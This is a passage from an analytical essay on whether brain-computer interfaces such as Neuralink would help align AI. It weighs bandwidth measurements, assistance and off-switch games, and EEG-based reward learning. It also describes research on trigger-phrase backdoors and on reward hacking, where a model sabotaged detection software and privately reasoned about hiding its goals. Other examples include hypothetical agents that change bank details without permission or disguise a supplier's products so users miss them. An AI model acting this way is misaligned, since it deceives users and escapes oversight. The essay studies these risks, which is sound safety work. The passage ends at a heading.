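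When the researchers trained a model on the same faulty code, but with requests explaining that it was for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. So the misbehaviour depended on the context in which the model learned to write the bad code as well as on the code itself. In another test, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. That model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent.

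The trigger result is a problem for anyone who wants to connect a tested model to a brain, because the same weights can behave harmlessly on one kind of input and harmfully on another. Ordinary testing is unlikely to cover the input that a brain decoder supplies. Nobody has shown that brain signals set off hidden behaviour, and there is no particular reason to expect them to. But a model's good behaviour with typed input is weaker evidence about the joint system than it seems.

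Betley and colleagues chose their faulty examples deliberately. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case closer to ordinary development, in which the model found the bad behaviour for itself. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task. They gave a model information about some ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's pipeline that they knew could be cheated on. One trick was to end the program early so that the automatic tests reported success.

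The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it became worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When they asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time, although nobody had ever rewarded it for sabotage. When they asked about its goals, it often reasoned privately about hiding them.

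Anthropic then gave the model standard safety training, using chat-like conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in many tests where it had to carry out a task as an agent. Neuralink connected an agent to its speech implant, so good behavior in chat would not be enough to show that a connected model is aligned.

The researchers also found remedies. In one, the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Both studies show that developers can reward one thing and get something else that they did not ask for. However, both created their conditions on purpose, and neither shows that the products people use today have hidden aims. The remedies all lie in how developers train the model, and an implant's user has no part in that training.

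A hypothetical agent might sometimes go beyond what it has permission to do, perhaps because it learned to put finishing the task first or because it judges limits badly. The cause may matter little to a user with an implant. If the user asks the agent to reorder groceries, it might change their bank details without permission to make the payment go through, and a perfect decoder would not prevent that.

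### What Altman and Musk concede

Two of the best-known advocates of merging have accepted much of this. One of them, Altman, wrote in a 2017 essay that algorithms optimise for whatever their creators tell them to. He also wrote that he could feel social media shortening his attention span, that it made him angry and unhappy more often, and that he was less likely to turn those feelings into useful change because he was chasing likes and outrage instead.

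His experience illustrates the relocation argument. He spent a great deal of time connected to these systems, and by his own account they influenced him more than he influenced them. The feeds became better at holding his attention, but nothing in his account suggests that their goals shifted towards the calmer life he wanted. One man's impression of his own habits proves little about implants, but advocates can't easily use it to show that closeness leads to shared goals.

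His concession is also too optimistic in one respect, because algorithms don't always do what their creators tell them to. The model in Anthropic's experiment sabotaged work that its creators wanted done. If algorithms always followed instructions, solving the alignment problem would only require finding creators with good intentions.

Musk's concession came about 25 minutes after he told Fridman that Neuralink might help with AI safety. He was explaining why developers should be careful about what they build into an AI. If something is its "fundamental utility function", he said, "it'll do whatever it takes to achieve that". His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith but also to keep them from knowing about it, so it decided to bring them there dead.

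Implants would not have saved the astronauts, because HAL would have learned more through a faster link about how much they wanted to live, but it would still have had both orders. Musk's own remedy is a change in training, not a faster link. He wants developers to train AI to stick rigorously to the truth, and never to train it to lie, even with good intentions. Fridman replied that almost any objective function has unintended consequences unless its designers are very careful, and Musk agreed.

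### The work that merging leaves, changes and adds

Some alignment tasks are no easier when the user is connected to the model through electrodes in their motor cortex. Developers still have to decide what to reward, find out what the model learned as a result, and correct the model if the two differ. They also have to repeat the checks whenever they retrain or replace the model.

Other tasks change form. Telling the model what to do in a given case may become quicker, though a noisy decoder can make it harder. Testing has to cover the whole chain from brain signal to finished action. Supervision could improve if, as niplav suggests, a person connected to an AI might follow its reasoning as it happens and notice, for example, an attempt to hide messages in it. It could also get worse if that person becomes the slow part of the system, under pressure to approve things they have not had time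 to consider.

If an implant can write to the brain, developers also have to protect the user from the model in ways that a chatbot on a screen does not require. niplav argues that people have had a long time to develop defences against manipulation through speech, but no time to develop them against manipulation at the level of neurons. An implant that only reads from the brain avoids this danger, but the AI would still learn about human psychology faster, and a clever enough AI might manipulate its user through whatever it displayed.

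The person's values need monitoring too, because the model's goals can come to match the person's through a change in either. If a grocery agent that favours more expensive brands taught a customer to prefer them, it would be perfectly aligned with that customer. To distinguish this from success, someone would need a record of what the customer wanted before the connection, and a way to ask the customer about it without going through the agent.

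## Whether a faster connection tells a model what to pursue

Musk's bandwidth argument is that slow human output creates the risk that AI will not do what people want. A faster connection would help only if people have more to send than their hands and voices can convey, and if the model then acts on what it receives. Neuroscientists have measured a good deal about what people can send, and what the model does with it can be partly calculated.

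### How fast the implants are

In 2024 Musk told Fridman that Neuralink would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and that he hoped for a megabit around 2029. On 30 October 2026 he posted that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports the post but cautions that Neuralink's speech prototype has no scientific or regulatory certification.

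The best cursor result so far is 11.32 bits per second, which Neuralink reported in October 2026 for a participant it calls P15. Its previous record was 10.39. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that the figure comes from the company's own technical publication, and that laboratories use different tasks and score them differently. Neuralink says the record exceeds the performance of most able-bodied people. Nobody has independently verified this, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), and the comparison depends on the task. Neuralink puts an ordinary mouse user at 8 to 10 bits per second, but in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study of an interface that needs no surgery, participants reached 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse and less than 0.5 with the interface.

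Data rates have risen, but more slowly than Musk forecast. In 2017 researchers at Stanford reported 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second for three participants, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. If the tasks are roughly comparable, the best rate has tripled in nine years. Musk's first milestone, 100 bits per second, is still almost nine times the record.

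Paradromics, a rival implant maker, claims a much higher rate in *Think Fast*, more than 200 bits per second in sheep. Its engineers played sequences of tones to the sheep, recorded from the part of the brain that processes sound, and used software to work out which tones had played. This is a good test of how much the hardware can pick up, but it doesn't measure expression, because the sheep weren't trying to communicate.

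### How much people have to send

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of a century and concluded that people process about 10 bits per second in almost any task. They count only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist hits about 10 keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist presses the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

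The hope behind an implant is that typists might be faster without using their fingers. Zheng and Meister therefore looked for tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, which amounts to 65 bits, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of roughly 12 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, but looking should take far less time if the hands were the bottleneck.

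Zheng and Meister call the contrary belief "the Musk illusion". Because a person could think many different things in the next second, it feels as though all of those thoughts are already in mind and ready to be expressed, but they come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

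The table lists these figures alongside those for the implants. The figures for the two language implants are converted from words to bits at Zheng and Meister's rate of one bit per letter.

| Activity or device | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, 110 characters a minute | about 2 | Scientific American |
| Neuralink speech prototype, 75 words a minute | about 6 | El Español |
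| Expert typing | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Neuralink cursor record | 11.3 | Chip.pl |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speech, across 17 languages | 39 | Zheng and Meister |
| Implant in sheep, reading tones | over 200 | Paradromics |
| Musk's forecasts | 100 to 1,000,000 | Fridman |

Ten bits per second is clearly a rounded figure. The 17-language study puts speech at 39 bits per second, while Zheng and Meister calculate 13 for English narration, probably because the two methods account differently for how predictable language is. Still, none of the human activities exceeds tens of bits per second. Musk's estimate that people produce less than one bit per second is compatible with this because he averaged over a whole day, including sleep.

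Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). That exception doesn't help the bandwidth argument much, because how a person keeps their balance reveals little about what they want from an AI. Jiang (2026) raises a more relevant doubt in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. All the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that an implant might reach. Jiang considers this an open question but suspects that no such stream exists, because the brain evolved to control a body and works at the body's pace. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Scientific American that neural engineering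 may never get past the limit, but that nobody really knows why it exists.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, whose company is Paradromics, accepts that people decide things at 10 to 50 bits per second but still defends faster implants. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a high-resolution picture to read a licence plate that takes only a few dozen bits to write down. Similarly, software may need a lot of raw brain data to recover a few bits of intent reliably. Angle has a commercial interest in this argument, but he is right. A large increase in recording capacity therefore doesn't imply a similar increase in what people can tell a model.

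When a connection runs faster than a person can choose what to say, the extra bits are things they have not decided to send. Jiang's examples are a word the person considered and then dropped, and an action the brain prepared and then cancelled. A decoder might pick these up and pass them on. A dieter's model could then receive every passing thought of cake and would have to guess which ones to act on. Jiang argues that brain activity becomes communication only when the person selects and confirms it, and that this step increasingly limits the rate as the hardware improves.

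A good implant is an enormous gain for someone who cannot speak or move, but the measurements suggest it would make deliberate communication at most a few times faster for someone who can already talk. Those measurements could be wrong, and a merger might one day transmit everything a person wants, instantly and without error.

### A perfect connection to a model with two goals

Suppose a grocery agent has such a connection. It has learned to give its customer what they want, but in training it also picked up a secondary goal, which is to favour products from one supplier. For tonight's order it can choose between two items:

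- Option A is the customer's favourite brand. It is worth 10 to the customer and 2 to the secondary goal.
- Option B is the supplier's brand. It is worth 7 to the customer and 9 to the secondary goal.

The model gives the secondary goal a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and gives the customer's wishes the rest. It then scores the options like this:

- Option A: 10 × (1 − *w*) + 2 × *w* = 10 − 8*w*
- Option B: 7 × (1 − *w*) + 9 × *w* = 7 + 2*w*

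The model picks A only if 10 − 8*w* is greater than 7 + 2*w*, so *w* must be below 0.3. When *w* is 0.1, A scores 9.2 and B scores 7.2. When *w* is 0.4, A scores 6.8 and B scores 7.8, so the model picks B even though it has an exact measure of how much the customer prefers A.

Better communication can still help up to a point. If a poor connection made the model estimate A's value to the customer at only 8, the model would pick A only with *w* below 0.125. A model with *w* at 0.2 would therefore wrongly reject A over the poor connection but choose it over a perfect one. A perfect connection cannot raise the threshold above 0.3, because the model's estimate of what the customer wants is already exact. A model with *w* at 0.4 will choose A only if someone reduces *w* below 0.3, and that weight comes from training.

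The example simplifies in one way that favours the critics. A real model has no explicit setting for *w*, and how much it favours the supplier could depend on its input. Perhaps a model gives more weight to what someone wants when it receives a vivid, detailed account than when it receives six words. A richer connection would then improve the model's choices without any retraining. This is possible, but only experiments could show whether particular models respond this way.

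### Letting the user reject the bad option

A better reply from advocates is that the customer doesn't need the model to have perfect goals, because a fast connection would let the customer notice B in time to reject it. Musk's hope of steering an agent the whole way, as people steer a cursor, is essentially the same idea.

The reply works when the customer sees the choice before it takes effect and can tell the two options apart, and when the model accepts the customer's rejection. Many everyday tasks meet these conditions. When a task doesn't, the customer can often undo the result, for example by returning groceries to the shop. A bank transfer to the wrong account is harder to reverse.

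Checking the agent's choices takes time, though, and an implant that only sends signals out of the brain speeds up only the customer's reply, which is already quick. Suppose the agent makes twenty choices and describes each in 30 words, or about 150 bits. At the reading rates Zheng and Meister list, the customer needs between one and two minutes to read all twenty descriptions. Approving or rejecting all twenty choices takes 20 bits, or about two seconds at today's rates. Speeding up the reading would require an implant that writes to the brain, and the person would still have to understand what it wrote.

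The threat of rejection can also change what the model proposes. The model with *w* at 0.4 scores B at 7.8 and A at 6.8. Suppose that if the customer rejects B, the model supplies A and loses 1 point for the wasted effort, leaving it with 5.8. If the customer catches B more than half the time, the model does better by offering A first. A faster connection could raise the customer's catch rate above half, which would be a benefit even though the model still preferred B.

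The benefit lasts only as long as the customer keeps checking. When the customer gets tired or busy, B becomes the model's better choice again. The same payoffs also give a model that plans ahead a reason to make B look like A, because the customer can only reject what they notice, and few people would notice a plausible substitute brand. The reply is therefore strongest when choices are frequent, visible and reversible, and the model is no better at hiding things than its user is at detecting them. It is weakest for a much more intelligent AI, which is the case Musk originally proposed merging to deal with.

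### Faster interaction and its limits

niplav makes a broader objection, that most proposals for merging only speed up what people can already do. Someone at a keyboard can give an AI feedback, inspect its workings and analyse its behaviour. Someone with an implant could do the same things sooner. If the implant makes a person twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as fast or capable.

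How long that takes depends on the size of the gain. If AI doubled in speed every year, a twofold advantage would last one year and a thousandfold advantage about ten. Ten years could matter a great deal to people trying to solve the alignment problem by other means. Musk hopes for a thousandfold gain, but Zheng and Meister's figures suggest that the human end of the connection can't supply it.

niplav's objection is weak where it assumes that more speed never changes what is possible. niplav partly concedes this, remarking that quantity of interaction "can have a quality of its own". Paradromics illustrates the point with a Super Mario game that is fluid with no added delay, clumsy with a delay of 200 milliseconds, and unplayable at 500, even though the player makes the same moves each time. Supervising an AI might have similar thresholds. A person who learns of an agent's mistake an hour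 later can only clean up after it, when learning of it sooner might have let them prevent it.

The Mario example involves delay rather than bandwidth, and it works because the game's designers built it for human reactions. An agent that compares a thousand shops in a second gives its user no time to react, however short the delay. For the user to intervene, the agent would have to slow down or pause at the choices that matter, and developers can build in pauses without an implant. So niplav's conclusion holds for a model that runs at its own pace, but it is too strong for one that waits for its user.

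Writing the essay made niplav somewhat more favourable to brain-computer interfaces, and niplav would raise the expected value of researching them for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, while admitting to not having thought much about the figure.

### A model built to ask

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a design in which extra bandwidth clearly would help. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. The paper turns this into a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players get the same reward, which is whatever the person values, but only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down as the two act.

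If a grocery agent worked like this, it might start out unsure whether its customer cares more about price or brand. When the customer passes over a well-known brand to save a few cents, the agent becomes more confident that price matters more. The customer also has a reason to teach the agent, and might reject a slightly expensive item early on that they would otherwise have accepted, so that the agent learns they care about price. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to solve such games with much less computation. This let them tackle larger problems, in which the human player did start to teach. The robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching and so served the person better.

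Musk's bandwidth argument is correct in an assistance game. The robot's only goal is the person's goal, and its only shortcoming is not fully knowing what that goal is, so every extra bit from the person reduces its ignorance. The robot is like the plant owner in Musk's comparison.

*The Off-Switch Game* applies the same idea to a single decision. The robot can act without allowing any interference, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person approve it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot believes that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting without allowing interference is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is, they approve the good action and stop the bad one, so proposing the action is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

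A better connection makes deferring even more valuable. If the answer the robot receives is wrong 10% of the time, because the person misjudges or the decoder misreads them, deferring is worth 4.6. If the answer is wrong more than about 43% of the time, deferring has negative value, and the robot does better to switch itself off.

A person's errors can also lead a confident robot to overrule them. If the robot thinks the action has a 90% chance of being good, acting at once is worth 7. Deferring to a person whose answer is wrong 20% of the time is worth 6.8, so the robot acts without asking. If a clearer connection cuts the errors to 10%, deferring is worth 7.9 and the robot asks. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how designers would need to make a robot uncertain enough about what an irrational person wants that it has reason to let them switch it off, but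 not so uncertain that it asks too often to be useful.

All of this depends on the robot counting the person's gains and losses as its own. Suppose the robot instead gets 10 from the action whether or not the person benefits, and everything else stays the same. Acting at once is now worth 10 to it, while deferring to a perfectly informed person over a perfect connection is worth 6, because the person stops the action 40% of the time. The robot therefore acts without deferring, however good the connection is.

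### What watching people cannot settle

Even a robot whose only goal is to give a person what they want has to work out what that is, and more data does not always help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from the fact that behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how they go about getting it. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

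Suppose a man on a diet orders cake every Friday night. He may want cake more than he wants to lose weight, in which case he is doing what he prefers. Or he may want to lose weight more but give in to temptation. He might even hate cake but be so bad at getting what he wants that he always chooses the worst option. All three explanations predict the same order every Friday, so watching him for another ten years would not show which is true.

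Most people would reject the last account as silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, does not justify rejecting it. Some absurd accounts are about as simple as any explanation can be, including the one in which people always want precisely what they do. To rule them out, an observer needs assumptions about how people go wrong, which cannot be learned from the behaviour alone.

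Their result is less discouraging than it sounds, because people work out each other's wishes every day. They can do this because they share a rough idea of what temptation and carelessness look like, and developers could give an AI similar assumptions. Most later work takes this approach. Malik and colleagues drop the requirement that the person in an assistance game be perfectly rational, but the robot then needs some model of how the person behaves. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a learner that takes part in the task and sees how its partner responds, and proves that certain environments are ideal for working out what the partner values.

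An interactive learner could offer to plan the dieter's food for the week on Sunday morning. If he leaves out the cake on Sunday and orders it on Friday, the learner has found a conflict that years of Friday orders would not have revealed. It still has to decide which choice reflects his real wishes. Most people would say Sunday's, but that is a judgement about what a person's real wishes are, and someone has to put it into the model.

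A faster connection would let the dieter explain himself at length. This would help if the model treats what he says as better evidence than what he orders, which is another assumption, though a reasonable one. Recordings from inside his brain might show a struggle on Friday nights that his orders hide, but someone would still have to decide which side counts. niplav doubts that the brain keeps a clear list of basic values, separate from plans and habits, for an AI to read. That leaves open whether developers could train a model on such signals anyway.

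### What would show that bandwidth helps by itself

An experiment could settle some of this. Researchers would train a grocery agent to favour one supplier, so that they knew its secondary goal in advance, and then freeze its weights. The same customers would use it over slow and fast connections. The relevant cases are those where the supplier's brand differs from the customer's favourite, the agent already interpreted the order correctly over the slow connection, and the customer can't review the choice.

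If the agent chose the customer's favourite more often in those cases as the connection got faster, bandwidth alone would be making the model serve people better, and the fixed weight in the grocery example would be a mistake. If it improved only when the customer could step in, supervision would explain the improvement. If it improved only on orders it had previously misunderstood, the faster connection would have fixed a communication problem, which is useful but doesn't change the secondary goal. To answer niplav as well, the researchers would have to show that the improvement persists with a more capable agent.

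Researchers could imitate much of a fast connection without surgery by having customers write at length about what they like before the agent starts. Someone who writes for an hour at 10 bits per second produces 36,000 bits, as much as a 1,000-bit-per-second connection would carry in 36 seconds. This would miss the customer's reactions while the agent works, but it would capture most of what Musk means by telling AI more. A long brief would probably prevent many misunderstandings but do less about the supplier. That result isn't certain, because models sometimes respond to their input in ways that nobody planned, as the trigger phrase in Betley and colleagues' experiment showed.

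## Whether brain signals could train the model

The relocation argument rests on the assumption that connecting a model to a brain leaves the model's weights unchanged. Someone who still hopes for a safe merger can reject that assumption and accept the rest of the argument. If the person's brain supplied the rewards used to adjust the model's weights, as well as its instructions, the model would keep learning from the person, and its goals might move towards theirs. This would also explain why the cleverer part of a joint system should want to serve the simpler one, which Musk's service argument left unexplained.

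### How the limbic system might train the cortex

Many neuroscientists think the brain learns partly from reward-prediction errors, which measure how much better or worse things went than it expected. The formula comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward:

error = reward received + (discount × value of the next state) − value expected

The value of a state is the total reward the learner expects to follow from it. The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner becomes more likely to repeat what it did after a positive error and less likely after a negative one.

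Suppose a slice of cake is worth 10 and the discount is 0.9. A man walks into an unfamiliar bakery expecting nothing and gets a slice. The error as he eats is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. After a few visits he values having a slice on his plate at 10, and the error moves to when he comes through the door. He had valued the doorway at 0, so the error there is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Once he values the doorway at 9, if the bakery has sold out, the error is 0 + 0 − 9 = −9. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found much the same pattern in monkeys. Neurons that release the chemical dopamine fired when the animals got unexpected juice, later fired at the signal that came before the juice, and fell quiet when the juice did not arrive.

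Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, is among those who argue that older brain structures supply much of the signal the cortex learns from. In his account, the cortex starts life with almost no knowledge, while the hypothalamus and brainstem respond from birth to hunger, pain, warmth and company. These older structures reinforce plans that lead to food or company, and the cortex becomes good at making such plans. His division of the brain doesn't quite match Musk's, because he counts some limbic structures, such as the hippocampus, among the parts that learn. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the cortex is blank at birth. But if Byrnes is broadly right, the cortex serves the limbic system, or something close to it, because that system trained it.

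For an AI layer to relate to a person as the cortex relates to the limbic system, the person's signals would have to change the AI's weights and influence it more than its earlier training did. In niplav's view, the limbic comparison is "leaky" because the limbic system is not a cleverer optimiser with goals of its own. The objection is stronger if it rests on where the goals came from rather than on which half is cleverer. The cortex never had another trainer, whereas a model like Grok arrives already trained.

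The signals would also have to reflect what the person wants, and the model would need to have no easier way to get them than doing what the person wants. Even the cortex doesn't fully meet this last condition. Cocaine raises dopamine although nothing good has happened, and people addicted to it can use their full planning ability to get more. The cortex can also overrule an urge, as when a dieter turns down cake. After a lifetime of training, the cortex usually serves the older structures, but it sometimes overrules them or gets their reward signals by a shortcut.

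### Machines that learn from the brain's error signals

Researchers have been training simple machines on brain signals for more than a decade. Most use the error-related potential, a small voltage change that appears at the scalp within about half a second of a person noticing that something has gone wrong. The person doesn't have to do anything to produce it, and electrodes on the scalp can record it, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, noted that fewer studies had used the signal to teach a machine than to correct it on the spot.

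In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues asked twelve able-bodied volunteers to watch a device search for a target that only the volunteer knew. The device was a cursor on a line of nine squares, then a simulated robot arm, then a real one. Each volunteer first watched about 350 movements, a fifth of them wrong, while a decoder learned to recognise the volunteer's reaction. The device then started moving at random and learned by using the decoder's output for each movement as its reward. The decoder was right only 72% to 74% of the time, but the devices reached their targets about 12 times in 100 movements, compared with about 2 for a device that kept moving at random. They also learned to reach targets that the decoder's training had not included.

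A learner can cope with verdicts that are wrong a quarter of the time by combining several. If the mistakes are random and each verdict is right 74% of the time, the majority of three verdicts on the same move is right 83% of the time, and the majority of five 89%. Combining verdicts doesn't correct systematic mistakes. If the person misses the same kind of error every time, more verdicts only make the learner more confident that the error was correct.

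Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, also used the brain signal as the only reward, but their participants both commanded and watched the robot. A participant made a hand gesture, and the robot, which was not programmed with the gestures' meanings, moved left, right or forward. It received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no error signal and 0 if it found one. Seven people worked with a simulated robot and seven with a real one, and two of them did both. The decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on wrong and right movements, was about 90% with both robots. On average, the simulated robots made about 10 mistakes in 90 movements, and the real ones about 5 in 60.

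Participants with the real robot could choose their gestures freely, so their reactions determined what the robot learned to do. For two of them, the decoder caught only about half of the robot's mistakes, and their robots made the most errors. The robot treated every mistake the decoder missed as if the person had approved it.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded the brain signals of five people as they watched software play three simple games. The decoder that interpreted these signals had an average score between 0.77 and 0.89 depending on the game, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A decoder trained on one game also worked on another. The software learned 2.25 times faster with the brain signals than without them.

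However, the software's goal came mostly from the game's designers, who had already decided that the game would reward it for winning. The volunteers' brain signals supplied an extra reward that helped it learn to win sooner. The weight of this extra reward started at 3 and shrank during training, to about 0.15 by the 240th game.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether people could give the same feedback by hand. They asked online workers to press one key for each right move in a maze and another for each wrong one. Excluding the least active workers, participants caught 53% of the wrong moves when moves came every 1.5 seconds and 22% when they came every half second. Brain signals seem to be a better source of feedback when events happen too fast for people to respond deliberately.

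Later work has used more complex machines, but the person is often less directly involved. Suzie Kim's *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) trained a simulated arm to carry a can past obstacles. The arm's reward depended on success and collisions, and it fell as the decoder's estimate of the chance of an error rose. The arm did about as well as one trained on rewards that an engineer had designed in detail. But the brain recordings came from an existing dataset of twelve people watching another robot, so they could not reflect anyone's judgement of this arm.

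Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people with near-infrared light, which can track blood oxygen in the brain through the scalp. They trained software to predict from the recordings how far an agent's actions were from near-optimal ones, and they present this as groundwork for training agents. They judged the actions against near-optimal policies, though the volunteers might have preferred something else.

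*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, March 2026) used brain signals to improve generated images. The researchers showed ten people 130 images each and trained a decoder to predict from their EEG whether they were satisfied. It was right 81% of the time on a set that excluded cases where people changed their minds. They then connected the decoder to seven image generators, and when it detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the request and the generator tried again. The share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 28% for the weakest model.

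The improvement was measured against each generator's first attempt, so some of it may have come from trying again. The weights of the generators and the language model never changed. The person's brain signals could prompt another attempt but could not indicate what was wrong with the last one.

*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews thirteen studies, which found decoder accuracies from 54% to 87%. All the studies took place in laboratories, and in most of them the researchers had programmed the robot to make mistakes at random. In two of the studies, the error signal was weaker in people who were doing mental arithmetic at the same time or had become bored. The signal may therefore be weakest when a supervisor most needs help, which would be a problem in everyday use.

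### Neural co-processors

Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has proposed a design that goes beyond rewards, a neural co-processor that both reads from the brain and writes to it. One artificial neural network uses brain activity to determine how to stimulate the brain, for example to help someone close their hand after a stroke. Nobody can calculate in advance how a particular brain will respond to a pulse, so a second network learns to predict the response. During training, the system compares the hand's movement with the correct one and passes the error back through the second network to adjust the first. The brain also adapts as the device learns.

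This comes closer to merging than dictating to Grok does, because the network and the brain change in response to each other. But the training needs a cost function, a formula that measures how far the result is from the intended one. For a paralysed hand, an engineer might use the distance between the fingers and the cup, which is easy to measure and reflects a goal the patient would almost certainly agree with. When Bryan, Jiang and Rao tested the design on a computer model of the brain areas that control grasping, they knew the right movement in advance.

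A device meant to help someone think better has no such obvious formula. Engineers could measure test scores or reported satisfaction, and the two would lead to different devices. They could also use a reward signal recorded from the person's own brain, but whoever wrote the cost function would still decide which of the brain's many signals to use and what counted as a high score.

### Brain data for developers

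In Long's alignment-aid proposals, developers use brain signals as training data. He credits most of the ideas to conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In the first proposal, a model learns to imitate a person's brain activity as well as their sentences. The hope is that it would learn to think about the sentences as the person does, rather than just produce the same words through some alien process.

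Another proposal is to use brain recordings to measure approval. In a training method called debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges who won. A recording could show much more about the judge's reaction than the verdict alone. Long's remaining proposal is to use recordings in value learning, where they would rule out some of the possible explanations for a person's choices.

He points out that developers would have to work out which recordings correspond to which feelings, and that they can't yet say whether the result would beat asking people to score things from 1 to 10. Facial expressions and pupil size would also provide more data, but the researchers he spoke to knew of no alignment work using them, partly because language is cheaper and still has much to offer. A commenter on his post thought implants might provide separate scores for approval, disgust and amusement, which people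 would struggle to rate all at once, but warned that some of the relevant areas lie deep in the brain.

Others have suggested working on a much larger scale. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like Grok, directly on human brain data. In *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, sixteen specialists discussed measuring the well-being of much of humanity with cheap devices and using the data to train AI. They also considered having an AI test people's reactions to its possible actions in real time, before it took them. They expected the approaches with the greatest benefit for alignment to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop, and worried that the hardware might arrive after AGI.

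None of these proposals requires people to merge with AI. Volunteers could provide the recordings in a laboratory, and everyone else could use the finished model through a keyboard. If brain data does help alignment, that would be a reason to use it in training, but it may be only a weak reason to give every user an implant.

### Teaching a model that already has goals

The learners in the robot and game experiments began with little or no training, and Zhang and colleagues did not change their models' weights. A model connected to a person's brain would start with tendencies from an enormous amount of earlier training, and these experiments don't show whether one person's reactions could change those tendencies.

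Suppose the person reacts to something the model does every three seconds for sixteen hours a day, or 19,200 times. If the decoder is right 74% of the time, each decoded reaction carries at most about 0.17 bits, so a day's reactions come to up to about 3,300 bits. A typist working at 10 bits per second could send as much in under six minutes. If the decoder were right 90% of the time, matching a day's reactions would take the typist 17 minutes. Brain signals still have an advantage because they take the person no effort and cover moments that nobody would bother to write about.

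Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's answers on unrelated subjects by training it on only 6,000 examples of faulty code. A person reacting every three seconds would produce that many reactions in five hours, so someone could plausibly change a large model through an implant. It is less clear that they could change it in the way they wanted. Nobody chose how Betley's model would generalise from its examples. Anthropic's safety training improved its misaligned model's behaviour in chat but not in many agent tasks, and training on a user's reactions might likewise improve only the behaviour that the user sees.

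Consider a grocery agent that already favours one supplier. It gets a reward of 1 when the customer's brain shows no error signal and 0 when it does, and the company adds 0.2 whenever the agent sells the supplier's brand. Suppose the decoder is perfect:

- The customer's favourite brand earns 1.
- The supplier's brand, clearly labelled, earns 0.2, because the customer always notices it.
- The supplier's brand in packaging that the customer notices one time in ten earns 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

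Training therefore pushes the agent towards the disguised product. The company can remove its bonus, but the favourite brand then scores only 0.1 higher, so training does little to remove a habit the agent already had. A better decoder would not help, because it can only detect errors the customer has noticed.

### Whether the signal shows what a person wants

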